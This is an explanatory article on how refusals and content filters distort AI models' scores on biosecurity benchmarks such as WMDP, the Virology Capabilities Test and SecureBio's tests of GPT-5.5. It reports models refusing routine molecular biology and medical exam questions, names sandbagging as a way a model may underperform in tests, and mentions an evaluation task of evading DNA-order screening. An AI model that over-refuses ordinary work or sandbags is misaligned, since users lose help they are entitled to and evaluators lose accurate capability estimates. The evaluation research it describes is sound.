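# Refusals and measured capability in biology: how safety-trained models score on dangerous-knowledge benchmarks

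## Refusals and what a biology score measures

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. For example, advice on why a virus culture keeps failing could help either a vaccine laboratory or a would-be attacker. AI companies therefore test how much dangerous help a model could give. They also try to stop the model from giving it through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and often through a separate filter.

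A model that refuses a test question gets no credit for it, just like a model that doesn't know the answer, so a low score alone can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or declined to give it. In published biology results, refusals have had no effect on some scores, lowered others, changed how models rank, and left a few tasks with no answers to score.

### Why developers test for dangerous knowledge

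Companies have tied their release rules to the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and it wants them during development too for a Critical model.

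Both thresholds concern ability. OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of what its models can do, and it judges separately whether the safeguards suffice. This separation is useful because a company that tested a model only with working safeguards in place could conclude that the model doesn't need them. The safeguards may also stop working later, when users find ways around them or when the company switches a filter off for trusted customers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce a filter at all, because it publishes the parameters and anyone can run and modify the model.

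Most of the evidence about ability comes from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with graded answers. Models with refusal training have scored high on two well-known ones, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test. Agentic benchmarks, such as ABC-Bench and ABLE, give the model tasks to carry out over many steps with software tools, and models have refused much of the work in them. Less often, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

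Ho and Berg also argued that low scores on these questions are more informative than high ones. A low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but the meaning of a high score is unclear because an exam leaves out most of the difficulty of real laboratory work. This reasoning makes refusals a bigger problem than they first appear, because a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer.

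### What a grader records

In a model refusal, the easiest case to recognise, the model itself declines to answer, or answers only in part and cites safety. The grader has text to read, perhaps an apology with an offer of something safer. The other case is an API filter. The API is the connection through which a tester's program sends questions to the model, and the filter is a separate system, run by the provider, that blocks a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have said. The grader may then get only an empty response and a status code. Both outcomes usually count as zero in a score over all items. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, logs them under different names, using "model refusal" and "content filter" in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

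Refusals are worth separating from capability, because a request that a filter blocks before it reaches the model gives no information about that model. Such blocks are common. Wintermute et al. (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on biological research tasks and found that the most frequent cause of refusals was API filters that acted before the agent had begun to reason.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides a cleaner demonstration because the testers had several configurations of one checkpoint (a saved state of a model). In one task, an agent tries to get a design past the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Every configuration with full production safeguards refused 100% of the requests, while an early configuration with the filters off refused 2.1%. Nearly all the refusals had therefore come from the filters rather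 than the model's own training. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters still off. A log of the production configurations that didn't separate filter refusals from model refusals would have shown 100% both before and after that fix.

Partial help is hard to classify as either a refusal or an answer. SecureBio counted an answer from GPT-5.5 as a refusal if it was incomplete and cited safety. Some of those answers still contained correct solutions, so on certain tasks the model's accuracy over all runs was higher than the share of runs it had not refused. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warns that such help could transfer to harmful inputs.

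Refusal counts can also be wrong because responses are mislabelled. Many graders use another language model or a list of stock phrases to identify refusals. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural rather than biological knowledge, human annotators reread 500 responses that a judge model had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 136 of them (27.2%). The mistakes were concentrated in a few models. Correcting the labels reduced the apparent loss from safety training for one small model from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9, but hardly changed the results for most of the others. That error rate may not carry over to biology, but errors that affect some models more than others can change how models rank. Classifiers can also miss refusals. In a check on a phrase-matching classifier for *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, all four disagreements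 involved hedged refusals, and the classifier's misses made the refusal count too low.

Fallback is the outcome a grader can most easily overlook. The provider passes a blocked request to a different, usually less capable, model, and the grader receives a complete answer with no sign of a refusal. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release documentation for Claude Fable 5 describes such a route. If a share *f* of the questions falls back, the first model gets a share *a* of the rest right, and the second model gets a share *c* of the diverted questions right, then the reported score is (1 − *f*)*a* + *fc*, which combines the results of two models under the name of one. A tester can separate them only if the provider reports which model wrote each response.

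### Raw scores, corrected scores and the range between them

Suppose the grader has sorted everything correctly and no fallback took place. Let *r* be the refusal rate, the share of benchmark items that the model refuses or a filter blocks, and let *a* be the accuracy on the items that remain. Two scores are in common use:

- raw score = (1 − *r*)*a*, the score over all items with each refusal counted as zero
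- refusal-corrected score = *a*, the score over answered items only

Neither number is the full score, meaning the score the model would have reached if it had answered everything. The full score is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, where *b* is the accuracy the model would have had on the items it refused. Nobody observes *b*, but it must be between 0 and 1, so the full score must lie between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*, a range whose width equals the refusal rate *r*.

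A hypothetical model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 60 right, so *r* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.7. Its raw score is 0.42 and its corrected score is 0.70. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 0.42, if it knew none of the 40 answers, and 0.82, if it knew all of them. For multiple-choice questions, the lower bound is a little too low, since random guessing among four options would get about ten of the 40 right and raise the score to 0.52.

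Refusals also increase ordinary sampling error, because they leave fewer answers to score. An accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when measured on 60 questions and about 14 when measured on ten. If a model refuses 90 questions on a 100-question test, its corrected score is based on only ten answers.

The raw score measures how much of this test an ordinary user could get this configuration to answer, as long as the refusals contain nothing useful. It is a poor guide to ability. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones of the same family on an index that combines several biology benchmarks. SecureBio attributes this to safeguards that providers added to refuse risky tasks. SecureBio points out in its GPT-6.2 Astra report that corrected scores describe performance on the questions a model answered, not the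 help users get under production safeguards.

OpenAI has also used a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is the top of the range. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 is a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same parameters as OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data and no further fine-tuning, but OpenAI set the limit on what it will answer further out. On a test of biological risk knowledge that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the results were these:

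| | Refusal rate | Score, refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra are separate products with identical parameters, but GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 15 points higher. It answered an additional 20% or so of the questions, which suggests that it got roughly three-quarters of those right and that GPT-6 Astra could have answered most of them correctly too.

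The choice of score also determined whether GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 80% on this test, which OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. The model scored 78.3% when refusals were counted as wrong and 85.0% when they were counted as right. The formulas would give 87.7% for the second figure, but the parts do not add up exactly because OpenAI scores the most frequent of 32 answers to each question. OpenAI kept the High classification. Using the top of the range is defensible for a company deciding on precautions, but that score becomes useless as refusals increase, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

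### When the refused questions differ from the rest

The refusal-corrected score equals the full score only if the model would have done as well on the refused items as on the others. Otherwise it is off by *r*(*a* − *b*). In the invented example, if the model would have answered half of the 40 refused items correctly, its full score would be 0.62, and the corrected score of 0.70 would be eight points too high. If it would have answered nine-tenths of them correctly, its full score would be 0.78, and the corrected score would be eight points too low.

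The questions a model refuses could plausibly be harder or easier than the rest. Safeguards react to topic, and questions about dangerous pathogens may require specialised knowledge that few people or models have. Removing those questions leaves an easier exam. But a filter can also react to a subject heading and block a question that any second-year student could answer. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused many medical exam questions that three other models all answered correctly. Excluding refusals can therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

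Comparisons between models suffer twice, because each model refuses its own selection of questions and so sits, in effect, a different exam. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, an older model that had declined most of a benchmark came out ahead on the remainder. One remedy is to compare models only on the items that all of them answered. Call the invented model X, and add a model Y that refuses nothing and gets 60 of the 100 questions right:

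| Questions | X correct | Y correct |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 that both answered | 42 (70%) | 45 (75%) |
| The 40 that X refused | no answers | 15 (37.5%) |
| All 100 | 42 (42%) | 60 (60%) |

X leads Y by 70% to 60% on corrected scores, but Y leads by 75% to 70% on the questions both answered. The corrected score puts X ahead only because X skipped questions that Y often got wrong.

We can also use Y's results on the refused questions to guess how X would have scored without refusing. On the questions both models answered, X got 42 right and Y got 45. If that ratio held on the 40 questions X refused, X would get about 14 of them right and score 0.56 overall. This is only a guess, because X may have been trained on more or less virology than Y, and the shared questions would not show the difference.

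A more serious problem with comparing models on shared questions is that the comparison drops every question that triggered any model's safeguards. Those questions are likely to include the most dangerous material, which the test was meant to cover. The remaining questions may rank the models correctly on general biology without showing which of them knows more about the subjects that worry biosecurity specialists. The shared set also shrinks with each added model, so adding one very cautious model changes the scores of all the others. If each model refuses 40% of the questions independently of the others, three models have about 22 questions out of 100 in common and five have about eight.

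### Getting the refused questions answered

No calculation can recover *b*, so someone has to get the model to answer. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Much of elicitation is unrelated to refusals, such as giving a model more time to reason, better instructions or software tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Outsiders often cannot check whether a company has done so because the documents that accompany new models tend to leave out the details, as Ho and Berg complained. These details affect scores. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's result on a SecureBio test of specialist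 biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had web search switched on and the models it was compared with did not, Infobae reports. That 2.4-point change is small next to the 15-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6.

Evaluators usually handle refusals by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which is made for testing and does not refuse. OpenAI's testers also call it "railfree". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* defines it as a version for which the provider has disabled its filters and which shows no learned refusal behaviour. The second condition is needed because a model can still refuse when the filters are off. With a helpful-only version, *r* is zero, so the range narrows to a single value and the raw and corrected scores are equal.

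The gain is largest where the released model refuses everything. On the DNA-screening task, the production configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra would have a raw score of zero, no corrected score because there are no answered items to divide by, and a range from 0 to 1. The railfree version scored 69.8%.

Outside evaluators now routinely ask for access to models without their safeguards. In its published principles, SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, so that it can assess what a model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. It also asks for disclosure of which configurations each test used. OpenAI gave METR (2026), which measures how well models carry out long software tasks, both the final and the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

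A helpful-only score applies to a case where every safeguard has failed, so it should not be used to estimate how much help a member of the public would get from the released product. It also rules out only one reason for a low score, refusals. OpenAI's framework lists another, sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. The remedy is either an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, again, a cautious upper bound. If a model's parameters are secret, only its developer decides who gets a helpful-only version. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's ordinary API, where it refused some questions, so they could report its accuracy only with those questions counted as wrong or left out.

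## WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test: high scores from models trained to refuse

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are two of the three public benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often in AI companies' biorisk evaluations. Models with refusal training score above human experts on both. Both tests leave out the most hazardous material, and one common way of scoring WMDP makes a refusal impossible.

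### The questions in WMDP-Bio

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, had 1,520 questions, but later evaluations use a set of 1,273. Every question has four options, so a model guessing at random scores about 25%.

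A public exam on how to make a biological weapon would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels, from general biology to directly dangerous instructions. WMDP-Bio tests the middle level, which includes expert virology and the published history of biological weapons. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or a component of it. They assume that a model's score on these questions rises and falls with its knowledge of the dangerous material.

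Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish. This screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues used privately to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for the more sensitive ones. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on both sets. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, though only for two fairly small models and only in the same four-option format.

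The screening probably also took out many of the questions most likely to provoke a refusal.

### Scoring by answer probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula gives token *i* the probability exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. A chatbot then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

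Li and colleagues gave the model each question, its four options and the word "Answer:", then compared the logits for the letters A, B, C and D. They counted the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. The model wrote no text, so it had no opportunity to refuse.

Suppose a model with strong refusal training produces these probabilities for the next token (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
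|---|---|
| "I", as in "I'm sorry" | 90% |
| A | 1% |
| B | 6% |
| C | 2% |
| D | 1% |

A person chatting with this model would almost certainly get an apology. The grader ignores the first row and records B, which earns full credit if it is correct. Training a model to apologise lowers the probability of all four letters, but that alone doesn't change which of them ranks highest. Because the grader always records a letter, the refusal rate is zero and the raw and refusal-corrected scores are equal. Refusal training could still shift the score a little, because any further training changes the model's parameters and may reorder some answers with close probabilities.

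Grading by comparing answer letters also makes a low score more trustworthy, because refusals cannot have caused it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker.

Many evaluations let the model write before it answers, especially evaluations of reasoning models. The model can then refuse, but it seldom does when asked only to pick a letter. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused between 0.0% and 0.4% of the questions on text-based biomedical benchmarks. Only Claude Fable 5 refused more often. Those benchmarks cover less dangerous material than WMDP, so the figures show only that the exam format itself doesn't make most models refuse. One likely reason is that the correct answer is already among the options, so picking a letter adds little information.

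A model can respond differently when asked about the same subject in an open question. Yi-34B scored 76.3% on the multiple-choice WMDP-Bio test, but it refused to answer one of the questions after Li and colleagues removed the options and changed the wording slightly. They reworded it to get a refusal, so the example illustrates the difference between the formats but doesn't measure how common it is.

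### WMDP scores beside refusal rates

A larger comparison comes from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab tested 18 models on WMDP-Bio and on two sets of requests that a model ought to refuse. HarmfulQA has 297 openly dangerous biology questions. SOSBench-Biology has 600 less obvious prompts about infectious and parasitic diseases, which its makers developed with the help of a language model to resemble realistic misuse. The lab ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 21 configurations in all. These are eight of them:

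| Model | WMDP-Bio accuracy | HarmfulQA refusal rate | SOSBench-Biology refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 87.1% | 89.9% | 95.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 86.3% | 89.9% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4% | 54.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning on | 83.4% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning off | 82.9% | 79.1% | 31.8% |
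| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 64.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 100% | 74.0% |

Shanghai AI Lab had the models write their answers, so they could have refused WMDP questions too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning got 87.1% of WMDP-Bio right, so if refusals counted as wrong, it refused at most 12.9%. It refused 95.6% of SOSBench-Biology.

Two models appear twice, with reasoning on and off, so each can be compared with itself without a change in parameters. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate on SOSBench-Biology rose by almost 28 percentage points, while Qwen-3-32B's refusal rate on HarmfulQA fell by 43 points. Both models' WMDP-Bio scores rose by less than one point, which is within the sampling error of a 1,273-question test. Reasoning might have improved Claude's answers while extra refusals lowered its score, but that would not explain why Qwen's score changed about as little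 when its refusals fell.

If refusals lowered WMDP scores, the models that refuse most should tend to score lowest. Across the 21 configurations, the correlation between WMDP-Bio accuracy and refusals is 0.39 for SOSBench-Biology and 0.09 for HarmfulQA, so any tendency is for models that refuse more to score higher. These correlations are fragile, and the SOSBench-Biology one rises to 0.67 without Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scores low and refuses a lot. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that hazardous knowledge and refusal "may be independent". A positive link is also plausible, since some of the companies with the most knowledgeable models may also put the most work into refusal training.

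The comparison is limited because the refusal tests and WMDP-Bio contain different questions. A model might refuse a SOSBench prompt about a subject it knows little about and still do well on WMDP-Bio, which covers other subjects. A stricter experiment would ask each WMDP question twice, once with answer options and once as an open request, and compare the results item by item. Li and colleagues did a very small version of this with a single reworded question.

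Shanghai AI Lab also combined its measurements into one safety score, which mixes knowledge with refusal. The score is the average of four numbers: the error rate on WMDP-Bio, the error rate on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the two refusal rates. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every dangerous request would score 50%. A model that got every knowledge question wrong and never refused anything would get the same score, even though only the first model has dangerous knowledge that it could reveal if its refusals failed.

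The lab suggested 55% as an early-warning line, below which a model needs stronger precautions. Under the lab's formula, Llama-3.1-8B gets about 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning about 53%. Claude refused more of the SOSBench prompts than Llama did, and it falls below the line mainly because of its greater knowledge. That may be the right result for a precautionary score, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a low score comes from high knowledge or few refusals.

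Another developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists WMDP as a measure of hazardous knowledge and separately requires the deployed system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A model that scores 90% on WMDP could therefore still meet that requirement.

WMDP-Bio has become less useful for telling models apart. All 21 configurations tested by Shanghai AI Lab beat the human baseline of 60.5%, which was the score of two domain experts who had up to a week and no outside resources. Zephyr-7B, with only 7 billion parameters, had already beaten that baseline in 2024 with 65.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.6% in the original paper, and a year later o4-mini scored only about six points higher, at 87.7%. By June 2025 Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely saturated, with scores close to the top of the range, and thought many of its questions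 were more like a science quiz than a real task.

Shanghai AI Lab's scores date from July 2025. The next edition of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and has no biology results.

### Unlearning lowers the score

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to help researchers develop unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves the knowledge in place. If unlearning works, a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain the knowledge. A successful method should therefore lower WMDP accuracy towards 25% without reducing the model's other abilities.

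Their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning or CUT, works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. It first compares the hidden states for two short prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice in a hazardous subject and one telling it that it is an expert. The difference between them, *h*, gives a direction from expert towards novice. Further training then minimises a sum of two terms:

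- the forget term, ‖*M*(*x*) − (*M*₀(*x*) + *ch*)‖², averaged over papers on hazardous biology
- the retain term, α‖*M*(*y*) − *M*₀(*y*)‖², averaged over ordinary encyclopedia text

Here *M* is the hidden state of the model in training, *M*₀ is that of the original model, and *c* and α are constants that set the strength of each term. The first term pushes the model towards a novice's state on hazardous text, and the second penalises any change from the original on harmless text.

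Li and colleagues measured accuracy before and after. MMLU is a general exam that covers many academic subjects, also with four options per question.

| | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP-Chem | 44.2% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
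| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |

WMDP-Bio accuracy fell almost to chance, while accuracy in chemistry, which Li and colleagues had not tried to remove, fell by only about four points. The last row shows that both models also lost nearly all their knowledge of introductory virology, including knowledge that students and vaccine researchers need. Li and colleagues suggested that companies could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

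A model that scores near chance can still hold knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, so Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from the model's hidden states. After training on half of the questions, the probe did only slightly better than chance on the other half. They also ran an automated attack on the reworded question that Yi-34B had refused. The original model produced the answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This is consistent with refusal training having hidden the answer and unlearning having removed it, though the attack covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

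In another experiment, further training reversed the removal. Li and colleagues applied CUT to the open-weight model Mistral-7B and then trained it on cybersecurity text, and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They tested this only for cybersecurity but concluded that CUT doesn't stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge in models whose parameters are public. It offers more protection when the developer keeps the parameters private and controls any further training.

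Mistral-7B had a low WMDP score before its retraining, so a low score alone doesn't show that a newer method will keep the knowledge from returning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP accuracy to compare a new unlearning method with an earlier one, RMU, on the small models Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. The new method reached lower WMDP-Bio accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on both models.

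### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mainly tests factual knowledge. SecureBio designed the VCT to measure whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong, which depends on practical knowledge that researchers often learn from colleagues. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six years. Together, 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then discarded any question that non-experts could answer with a web search.

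The final test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and the test-taker can answer in open-ended or multiple-choice form. SecureBio chose virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods, but left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

For the human baseline, expert virologists answered questions that SecureBio had matched to their own specialities. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio compared the models with the experts in two ways, by accuracy on the whole test and by the share of experts that each model beat on the same questions:

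| | Accuracy | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

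The specialists' average of 22.1% looks surprisingly low. Each answer key is what a few virologists agreed on. According to SecureBio, individual experts often miss this consensus, while models have learned it from the writings of many researchers. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may also be right, because SecureBio found a few questions where several models consistently disagreed with the key.

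SecureBio gives these accuracies without refusal rates, but o3's lead over the experts holds whether refusals were counted as wrong or left out. If they were counted as wrong, they can only have lowered the models' scores. If they were left out, o3 would have had to refuse about half of the test, and be unable to answer any of the refused questions correctly, for its full score to drop to the experts' 22.1%.

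Models are unlikely to have refused many questions in these early results, given the subject matter. SecureBio stresses that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) doesn't measure hazardousness as such, since every technique in it is a standard method that researchers use daily for beneficial work. A high score shows that a model can give expert advice on those methods. SecureBio argues that this ability applies equally well to more dangerous methods, but the test can't show whether the model would give advice on them.

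Ho and Berg judged the VCT substantially more informative about biorisk than WMDP because it targets practical knowledge relevant to creating animal pathogens. In June 2025, models also had more room to improve on the VCT than on WMDP. One objection to the test is that a person would need to know a good deal of virology to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly agrees, but replies that tutorials and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck and have such questions.

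The early results also led to calls for more safeguards. SecureBio suggested that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to enable mass harm. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) proposed default filters that companies would lift for researchers they had vetted.

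## SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The early VCT scores came without refusal rates. In 2026, SecureBio published both scores and refusal rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it had tested before release on the VCT and three other tests. With OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question. A few older models refused large parts of the same tests but scored higher on the questions they did answer. SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its refusal training, which comes closer to a controlled experiment.

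SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran the static benchmarks on the later checkpoint at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. OpenAI switched off its API filter for biology during the tests, so any refusal came from the model itself. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, on 23 April.

### Four knowledge tests

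SecureBio modelled two of the newer tests on the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, such as getting bacteria to take up DNA. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work on human viruses that a panel considered especially open to misuse, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. Because the tests are built alike, if a model refuses far more of the HPCT than of the MBCT, the difference is probably due to the subject matter.

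World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on advanced biology that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer. The model writes a free-form answer, and the grader checks it against a list of points the answer must or must not contain.

Guessing helps very little on any of these tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), each virology question that SecureBio supplies to OpenAI has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false one. Marking statements true or false at random would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. A model that refuses to answer therefore gives up little chance of a lucky guess, compared with a one-in-four chance on WMDP.

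The three newer tests are not public. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe them as measuring abilities that matter for real-world misuse and go beyond textbook knowledge. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several AI companies, which could train models on the questions. SecureBio forbids this and also keeps some questions that it shares with nobody. It regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest, since a model that had learned leaked questions would do worse on the private ones. Because the tests are secret, outsiders studying refusals can't check whether the questions a model refused were hard.

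### GPT-5.5's scores

| Test | Score | Samples refused |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% ± 0.3 | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% ± 0.5 | none |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

Refusals had little effect on these scores. On the first three tests, the raw and refusal-corrected scores are practically the same. Even on the HPCT, answering every question could have raised GPT-5.5's score by only 0.1 points.

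SecureBio ran the model through each test at least ten times, and the ± figures probably describe how much the score varied between runs. They are too small to include the uncertainty from which questions are on the test. That uncertainty alone gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a score of 53% on 96 questions, and almost 3 for 52% on the VCT's 322 questions. GPT-5.5 would score nearly the same on a rerun of WCB, but it could score noticeably higher or lower on 96 new questions of the same kind.

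GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert who took the VCT. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so, but no earlier OpenAI model had. The experts often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are less certain than the model's. On WCB, one expert who answered just two questions scored higher than GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of WCB than of the HPCT, even though SecureBio chose the HPCT's viruses for their potential for misuse. The answer format may be why. WCB requires a written explanation, while the VCT, on which SecureBio modelled the HPCT, can be answered by selecting statements. The WMDP results suggest that models seldom refuse when they only have to select an answer. On WCB, a refusal rate of 4.9% is about five questions per run.

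### Older models that scored higher on fewer answers

Two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT when SecureBio excluded refusals. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Claude Opus 4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the MBCT, where it had refused more than half of the questions. The MBCT covers routine molecular biology methods, so Opus 4's safeguards were blocking much more than questions about dangerous viruses.

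The order changes if refusals count as wrong. Claude Opus 4 answered less than 10% of the HPCT, so its raw score there must be below 10%. Its raw score on the MBCT must be below 50%, compared with 56.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 answered 65% of the HPCT, so it would have needed to get nearly all of those questions right to match GPT-5.5's 64.7%.

Neither ranking shows which model knows more. If Claude Opus 4 had answered the whole HPCT, its score could have been anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide. Its corrected score comes from the few questions its safeguards didn't block, which may well be the least sensitive ones on the test. Running the test ten times reduces random error in the score but gives no information about questions the model refuses every time.

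SecureBio warns readers about this in its charts. It draws a model's score as a faint point if the model refused more than 25% of a test, and adds a warning sign if it refused more than 90%. On the MBCT, SecureBio says that GPT-5.5 scored higher than any leading model that answered more than half of the questions. These conventions are reasonable, but a model that refused 24% of a test still gets an ordinary point, even though it could have scored up to 24 percentage points higher if it had answered every question.

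Differences in safeguards also affect the comparison with GPT-5.4. In reporting results from BioTIER, a separate test of whether models refuse the right biology prompts, SecureBio notes that GPT-5.4's refusals include those of its filters, whereas GPT-5.5's filters were off. SecureBio doesn't say whether GPT-5.4's filters were also on during the knowledge tests, but they probably were. If so, the HPCT refusal rates of 35% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for GPT-5.5 compare a model plus its filters with a model alone, so they can't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse less.

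A refusal rate measured with filters on may soon change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores changed from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that providers were modifying their filters. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT, but it might have refused a different share in another week, and its corrected score would then have been based on a different set of questions.

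A fairer comparison would score GPT-5.5 on only the questions that GPT-5.4 answered. This would be easy because GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing, so it answered nearly all of those questions too. If GPT-5.5 scored well above 64.7% on them, GPT-5.4's lead would come at least partly from answering easier questions. SecureBio publishes only overall statistics so that companies can't work out which tasks to optimise for, but a single score on the shared questions would fit that policy.

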